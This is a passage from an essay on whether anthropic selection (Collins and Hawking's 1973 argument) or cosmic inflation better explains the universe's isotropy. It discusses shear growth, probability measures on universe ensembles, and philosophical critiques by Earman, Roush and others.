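| Much shorter than c/H | t^((1−2s)/3) | s < −½ |

Ripples grow fastest along an axis that contracts, where s is below −1. In one example, s is −√3 and the ripples are short. A density excess of 10⁻¹⁰ of the average at the Planck time then grows to equal the average density after about 5 million Planck times, compared with 10¹⁵ Planck times in an isotropic universe.

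This is still far from a galaxy. Short ripples do not grow along an axis with s above ½, and at least one such axis always exists. Strong shear would therefore tend to pile matter into sheets, and it is unclear whether the sheets would break up into anything like galaxies. Dimastrogiovanni and colleagues studied the period before inflation, and their equations hold only while the excesses are small.

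The evidence is more direct for weak anisotropy. *Measuring the Tidal Response of Structure Formation* (2020) describes simulations of matter clustering in a universe that expands faster along some axes than others. Haloes, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, still appear, but the uneven expansion affects their shapes. Beltrán Almeida, Motoa-Manzano and colleagues calculated how a late phase of slightly anisotropic expansion would alter the growth of structure in *Structure formation in an anisotropic universe* (2021). They treated the anisotropy as a small correction that peaks between the release of the microwave background and today. An older result is more general but uses Newton's theory of gravity. Szekeres and Rankin showed in *Homogeneous Newtonian Cosmologies and Their Perturbations* (1977) that the Jeans criterion, which determines whether a cloud's gravity can overcome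 its pressure, applies in all homogeneous universes, including those with shear and rotation.

So a universe with modest shear could very probably contain galaxies and observers. None of these studies simulated galaxy formation in a universe whose shear stays comparable to its expansion rate. Without that result, the claim that life requires isotropy has no firm basis, and the argument depends on its third premise.

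### From the critical rate to isotropy

Hawking defended the third premise by considering how much time anisotropy has to grow or decay. In a universe that expands much faster than the critical rate, matter soon becomes too thin to affect the expansion, and anisotropy then has time to become large. A universe that expands much more slowly recollapses before its anisotropy dies away. Only a universe near the critical rate expands for long enough, with enough matter, for the expansion to become isotropic.

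The theorem behind this covers universes that are exactly flat, contain pressureless matter and start out close to a Friedmann model, but observers need much less than exact flatness. Most universes that satisfy the second premise are slightly open or slightly closed, and exactly flat ones have measure zero. In a slightly open universe of type VII_h, shear decays while matter dominates and then levels off, so how isotropic it looks to its inhabitants depends on how much shear it began with.

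A density close to the critical value also does not guarantee low shear. In a type I universe, H² is the sum of a matter term and the shear term σ²/3. If the density is 90 per cent of critical, the shear term makes up the other 10 per cent and σ/H is about 0.55, which is very anisotropic. The third premise therefore needs an additional assumption, that the shear either began small or had enough time to decay before observers appeared. Collins and Hawking had hoped to avoid such special assumptions about the beginning of the universe.

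### Would one galaxy be enough?

Even if the argument from galaxies to isotropy is sound, it might explain too little, because people need only one galaxy and the microwave background is uniform across the whole sky. Hawking made this objection in *A Brief History of Time* while criticizing the strong anthropic principle. He wrote that life on Earth requires the Solar System and perhaps the rest of our galaxy, where earlier stars made the heavy elements. But he saw no reason why it should require all the other galaxies, or a universe that looks so similar in every direction.

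The Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose put a similar objection in terms of entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements produce the same overall state. Ordered states have low entropy, so they are improbable if arrangements are chosen at random. Penrose estimated the chance of a universe as orderly as ours at one in 10 to the power 10¹²³. The chance that random collisions of particles would assemble the Solar System and its inhabitants is about one in 10 to the power 10⁶⁰, which is tiny but vastly greater. If the existence of observers were all that needed explaining, a small pocket of order in a disordered universe would be a far more probable way to produce them. Selection alone would then lead us to expect chaos beyond our immediate surroundings.

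Collins and Hawking have a good reply, which is that expansion cannot be near-critical around one galaxy alone. All the universes in their ensemble are homogeneous, so at any given time the average density, the expansion rate and the shear are the same everywhere. Conditions that allow a galaxy to form in one place therefore allow galaxies to form everywhere, and if shear dies away here, it dies away across the whole visible universe. Life may not need distant galaxies or a sky that looks the same in every direction, but a homogeneous universe with the conditions for one galaxy will have both.

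The reply works only if the ensemble leaves out inhomogeneous universes, and Penrose's estimate includes them. If they are allowed, a patch with the right density and expansion rate can lie inside a universe that is quite different elsewhere, much as a collapsing region behaves like a small closed universe within an open one. Hawking estimated that the observable universe contains about a million million galaxies, so a patch large enough for one galaxy would need only about one part in 10¹² of the matter we can see. Collins and Hawking assumed homogeneity, and their selection argument doesn't explain why the smooth region around us is so much larger than such a patch.

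## Does “because we are here” explain the isotropy, and does inflation do better?

The last sentence of the 1973 paper answers the question in its title with "because we are here". This cannot be right as an ordinary causal claim, because the microwave background was already almost uniform more than thirteen billion years ago, and our existence today cannot have caused that. According to Ellis, the sentence seemed to reverse cause and effect, which made many readers suspicious of the anthropic principle.

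Ellis defends the answer "because we are here" as part of a proposal about many universes, which the paper had introduced earlier. Under that proposal, observers live in only some universes, so only those are ever seen, but the observers don't make them isotropic. Collins and Hawking put it more carefully in their abstract, saying that if there are infinitely many universes with all possible beginnings, the isotropy we observe is "simply a reflection of our own existence".

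Carter held that, without an ensemble of universes, the existence of observers allows a physicist to predict isotropy but not to explain it. Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, illustrates the difference with the story of Harry, whose car plunges over a cliff and who wakes in a clean bed with no broken bones. Harry should not be surprised to find himself unhurt, since he could hardly have found himself mangled, but he can still reasonably wonder why he survived. If a million drivers had gone over the same cliff, a few survivors would be no surprise, and only they could wonder about it. Earman concludes that Collins and Hawking did not confuse the two questions, because they relied on an ensemble and not on the needs of life alone.

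Earman also shows why selection doesn't help explain the isotropy if there is only one universe. Each possible universe is a point on an imaginary dartboard, and the isotropic ones together cover no area. One dart, thrown at random, determines which universe becomes real. The fact that only isotropic universes contain observers doesn't make the dart more likely to land on one.

### What the ensemble explains

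The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush doubts that even the ensemble explains isotropy. In *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles* (2003), Roush argues that if all possible universes exist, isotropic ones exist too, but Collins and Hawking did not say why all of them exist or how any universe comes into being. Roush compares them to a doctor who tells a worried mother that every newborn has a soft skull. The mother learns that her baby is normal, but not why babies have soft skulls.

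The ensemble also changes what needs explaining. If "the universe" means everything that exists, it is mostly anisotropic, so there is no isotropy of the whole to explain. If it means the universe around us, our existence is evidence that it is isotropic but doesn't explain why. We can likewise work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Our need for isotropy does explain the conditional fact that if we observe a universe, it will be isotropic. Roush considers this trivial, because it follows immediately from the premise that we need isotropy.

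Roush concludes that the stress in "because we are here" should fall on "here". On this reading, we thought that everything was isotropic because we had seen only our own part of it, and Collins and Hawking explained that mistake in the tradition of Copernicus, without giving human beings a special role in physics.

Roush is right that the ensemble is assumed and not explained, but the conclusion seems too strict. A coarse net explains why a catch contains only large fish, but not why large fish exist. Similarly, if the ensemble is real and the link from galaxies to isotropy holds, we know why observers see isotropic universes even though most universes are not isotropic. This explanation is worthwhile only for someone who already has reason to believe in the ensemble.

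### Is isotropy evidence for other universes?

Collins and Hawking offered no independent evidence for other universes. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie thought that our universe's suitability for life could provide it. His chief reason, quoted in Smith (1985), was that given enough varied universes, conditions somewhere would eventually suit life.

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that some explanations of this kind commit an "inverse gambler's fallacy". A gambler walks into a room, sees a double six and concludes that the dice have been rolled many times. The conclusion does not follow, because earlier rolls have no effect on this one. Hacking was criticizing John Wheeler's idea of a universe that repeatedly collapses and re-expands with new properties. He exempted Carter's ensemble, in which every possible universe exists, because it must include one like ours. Collins and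 Hawking's ensemble has the same form, so they do not commit the fallacy when they infer from it that isotropic universes exist. That still leaves open whether anything we observe supports the ensemble.

Leslie replied that the comparison with the gambler leaves out a selection effect. The gambler could have walked in on any roll, but nobody can find themselves in a universe without observers. If the casino admits a gambler only after a double six, being admitted is good evidence that there have been many rolls. Opponents answer that the existence of other universes, however many, does not make it more likely that this particular one would suit life. Roush describes the dispute as unresolved.

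Even if Leslie is right, isotropy adds nothing to the evidence for an ensemble of universes, because according to Collins and Hawking, any universe with observers will almost certainly look isotropic, whether it is the only one or one of many. The existence of observers might still favour the ensemble. Roush also objects that the ensemble was designed to fit the fact it is meant to explain. Someone who sees a red tomato and does not know why it is red would not conclude that tomatoes of every possible colour exist.

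### The probability problem

Suppose that the ensemble does exist. Collins and Hawking then need to show that most universes with observers are isotropic. Let μ be a measure on the ensemble, C the set of universes that contain observers, and I the set of isotropic ones. The fraction they need is

μ(I and C) / μ(C)

and it should be close to 1. But they identified C with universes that have "just the escape velocity", meaning exactly the critical rate. These have measure zero, so the fraction is 0/0 and has no definite value. Earman says only that this case needs "a more elaborate ploy".

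One remedy is to consider universes whose expansion rates lie within a small range around the critical rate, then shrink that range to zero. The answer then depends on how the range is defined. Let s be the share of H² that comes from shear, and suppose that all values of s from 0 to 1 are equally common. If "nearly critical" means that the curvature term is less than a small fixed fraction of H², then 10 per cent of nearly critical universes have s below 0.1. If it means that the curvature term is less than the same fraction of the matter term, the figure is 19 per cent, because universes with little shear have more matter and so a wider range. Both ranges shrink to the same exactly critical universes, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either definition.

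Collins and Hawking could not show that every universe with observers is isotropic, so they still needed a measure, which Carter had hoped to avoid. In their abstract, they claim only that critical universes approach isotropy "in general", meaning most of them but not all.

How the ensemble arises also matters. One that contains every possible beginning includes exactly critical universes, even though they have measure zero. But Earman points out that if a random process produces the universes one after another, or if they are randomly varying regions of one infinite universe, a feature of measure zero has no chance of appearing in any of them, so selection cannot explain why we see it.

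Nearly critical universes avoid these difficulties because they can have positive measure. They need to look isotropic only until now, so whether they do depends on how much shear they start with.

In type I universes, the COBE limit on present-day shear corresponds to σ/H of about 10⁻⁴ when the microwave background last scattered. If σ/H at that time was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, only one universe in 10,000 would be as isotropic as ours. If it was equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten range between 10⁻²⁰ and 1, 80 per cent would be. The requirements for galaxies do not determine which distribution is right.

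The argument would therefore need a measure that gives a finite, nonzero weight to the universes in which galaxies form, and most of that weight to those with little early shear. Physicists would have to justify the measure without appealing to the isotropy the argument is supposed to explain, and decide whether to count universes or observers. An infinite open universe with galaxies contains infinitely many galaxies, while a closed one contains a finite number, so counting observers could give open universes all the weight. Ellis cites a calculation by Roberto Trotta and Glenn Starkman that shows how much such choices matter. They weighted universes by the number of observations their inhabitants could make, and concluded that anthropic reasoning cannot explain the cosmological constant unless some deeper theory fixes the weighting.

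The lack of a measure also weakens the original puzzle. In *Anisotropic and inhomogeneous cosmologies*, MacCallum argues that we cannot call our universe's near-critical density improbable without justifying a probability distribution for it. Likewise, isotropy's zero measure among homogeneous universes does not by itself make it unlikely, because a measure of volume need not be a measure of probability.

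### How inflation removes shear

Collins and Hawking assumed that ordinary matter had always dominated the expansion. Alan Guth's 1981 proposal of inflation abandoned that assumption for a brief period in the early universe. Ellis (2008), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, gives the equation that governs acceleration in a Friedmann universe. In units where c = 1, it is

3(d²a/dt²)/a = −4πG(ρ + 3p) + Λ

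where Λ is the cosmological constant. Ordinary matter satisfies the strong energy condition, so it slows the expansion. A positive Λ speeds it up, and so does a field with enough negative pressure. In the simplest kind of inflation p = −ρ, the energy density of the field stays constant, and distances grow exponentially.

In a type I universe, σ still falls as a⁻³, but H is now constant, so σ/H falls as a⁻³ too. Sixty e-folds of inflation, each of which multiplies distances by e (about 2.7), reduce σ/H by a factor of about 10⁷⁸.

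The effect is weaker in type VII_h, where uneven curvature renews the shear. The curvature falls only as a⁻², so sixty e-folds reduce σ/H by about 10⁵². After inflation, the curvature grows again relative to H². If distances have since grown by a factor of 10²⁸, this growth is also about 10⁵² and cancels nearly all of the reduction. But a few more e-folds solve the problem, since six lower the present shear by a further factor of about 160,000.

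Turner and Widrow (1986) concluded in *Old Inflation is not Prevented by Large Amounts of Anisotropy* that anisotropy does not prevent any inflation that would otherwise have succeeded. They found an error in John Barrow and Michael Turner's 1981 argument that large initial shear could stop inflation. They studied type I universes, where H equals 1/(3t) while shear dominates, however strong the shear was at the start. The constant energy that drives inflation therefore takes over at the same time in every case. They also concluded that about sixty e-folds of inflation make the anisotropy undetectable today.

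Robert Wald, a relativist at Chicago, proved a more general result in 1983. Physicists call it a cosmic no-hair theorem, because the universe loses nearly every trace of its initial irregularity. Wald assumed a homogeneous universe that is expanding at the start, a positive cosmological constant, and other matter that has non-negative energy density and satisfies the strong energy condition. The proof uses two of Einstein's equations. If R is the curvature of space, they are

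3H² = Λ + 8πGρ + σ² − R/2

dH/dt = Λ/3 − H² − 2σ²/3 − 4πG(ρ + 3p)/3

In every Bianchi type except IX, R is zero or negative, so the first equation implies that H² cannot be less than Λ/3. The second implies that H falls exponentially towards this limit, on a timescale of √(3/Λ). As 3H² approaches Λ, the other terms on the right of the first equation, including σ², must all approach zero because none of them can be negative. Shear therefore dies away even in type VII_h, where Collins and Hawking had found that it generally persists. A type IX universe might recollapse first, so Wald also had to assume that Λ was large enough compared with its initial curvature.

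Wald's theorem applies to a true cosmological constant, whereas inflation has to end. But by the time inflation ends, the shear is so small that it can remain imperceptible once ordinary expansion resumes.

### Why the isotropy is local

Inflation, as Barrow describes it, enlarges a patch that was once small enough for light to cross, rather than smoothing everything. At 10⁻³⁵ seconds, such a patch was about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ cm wide. Ordinary expansion by a factor of 10²⁸ would have made it only 60 metres wide today. To cover the visible universe, about 10²⁸ cm across, the patch needs roughly 56 extra e-folds, which an exponential expansion from 10⁻³⁵ to 10⁻³³ seconds could supply.

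Large irregularities still exist, but inflation has pushed them far beyond the region we can see. Because it does not turn them into heat, it avoids the objection that ruled out Misner's explanation based on friction. In Barrow's approximate solution for universes that are not homogeneous, each observer's surroundings become smooth and isotropic exponentially fast, while the geometry can still vary arbitrarily over much larger distances.

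Inflation explains why the smooth region is so much larger than one galaxy requires, which the anthropic argument did not explain for a universe that need not be homogeneous. Any patch that inflates for long enough will cover the whole visible universe, regardless of how large a smooth region observers need.

Inflation could also produce the ensemble of universes that Carter, Collins and Hawking simply assumed. Ellis notes that many separate expanding regions form in chaotic inflation, a version proposed by Andrei Linde, and that these could serve as the ensemble. In 1987 Earman thought Linde's idea was the best hope for anthropic reasoning, though still speculative. But a region that has inflated for long enough is isotropic whether or not it contains observers. Anthropic selection might therefore explain why we live in a region that inflated, but it would no longer be needed to explain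 why the shear is low.

### Does inflation work from any beginning?

C. B. Collins and John Stewart had already raised a general objection to smoothing processes in 1971. Einstein's equations are deterministic, so one can choose a very anisotropic present state and calculate backwards to the initial state that leads to it. MacCallum applies this objection to inflation, which may reduce anisotropy enormously but cannot produce isotropy from every possible initial state.

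Barrow replies that these beginnings may be physically impossible. If shear and radiation have equal energy today in a type I universe without inflation, the shear would have needed 10⁶⁴ times the radiation's energy when the radiation was at the Planck density. If the shear was at the Planck density instead, the radiation must have been 10⁶⁴ times weaker, which seems very strange at a time when all forms of energy were interacting. The reply is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about energies at which no tested theory applies.

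Inflation must also get started, which requires that the universe not recollapse first and that the field driving inflation come to dominate. Some calculations with a natural measure on Friedmann universes suggest that most never inflate, because the field's kinetic energy vastly exceeds the potential energy that drives inflation. Barrow objects that the two energies would have to differ by an enormous factor at the Planck density, and he would exclude any beginning in which either exceeds that density, but others disagree.

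Inflation therefore faces the probability problem too. MacCallum says that supporters of inflation "cannot have it both ways". If they assume a probability distribution to call near-critical density surprising, they must accept that, under some distributions of initial anisotropy, inflation would not produce a universe like ours. Even so, inflation requires less than the anthropic argument. It needs initial conditions that let inflation start and last long enough, but the shear at that point may be large. Collins and Hawking needed the shear to have been small already, or to have had time to decay by itself.

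MacCallum also warned in 1992 that anisotropy could grow again in the distant future, since inflation never destroys it completely. Astronomers had not yet discovered that the expansion is accelerating today. If a true cosmological constant is causing this acceleration, Wald's theorem also applies to the future, and any remaining shear will continue to decay.

### What lies beyond the visible universe?

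The Collins–Hawking argument also appears in recent work on how much anyone can know about the universe as a whole. In *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, the philosopher Daniel Linford asks whether we could establish that all of physical reality had a beginning. He builds on theorems by David Malament and J. B. Manchak, which imply that for almost any spacetime there is another, with a different overall structure, in which some observer could see exactly what any given observer sees in the first. The inhabitants of the first spacetime could therefore never tell by observation that they do not live in the second.

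The visible universe is homogeneous and isotropic, but Linford argues that it is a poor guide to the rest if either of two explanations of its isotropy is correct. In the Collins–Hawking ensemble, most universes are anisotropic, and we live in one of the exceptions. In inflation, the visible universe grew from a tiny region that may have been unlike its surroundings.

Inflation supports this answer better than the 1973 argument does. Every universe that Collins and Hawking considered is homogeneous, so their ensemble gives reason to doubt inferences from our universe to others, but not from the visible part of our universe to the rest of it.
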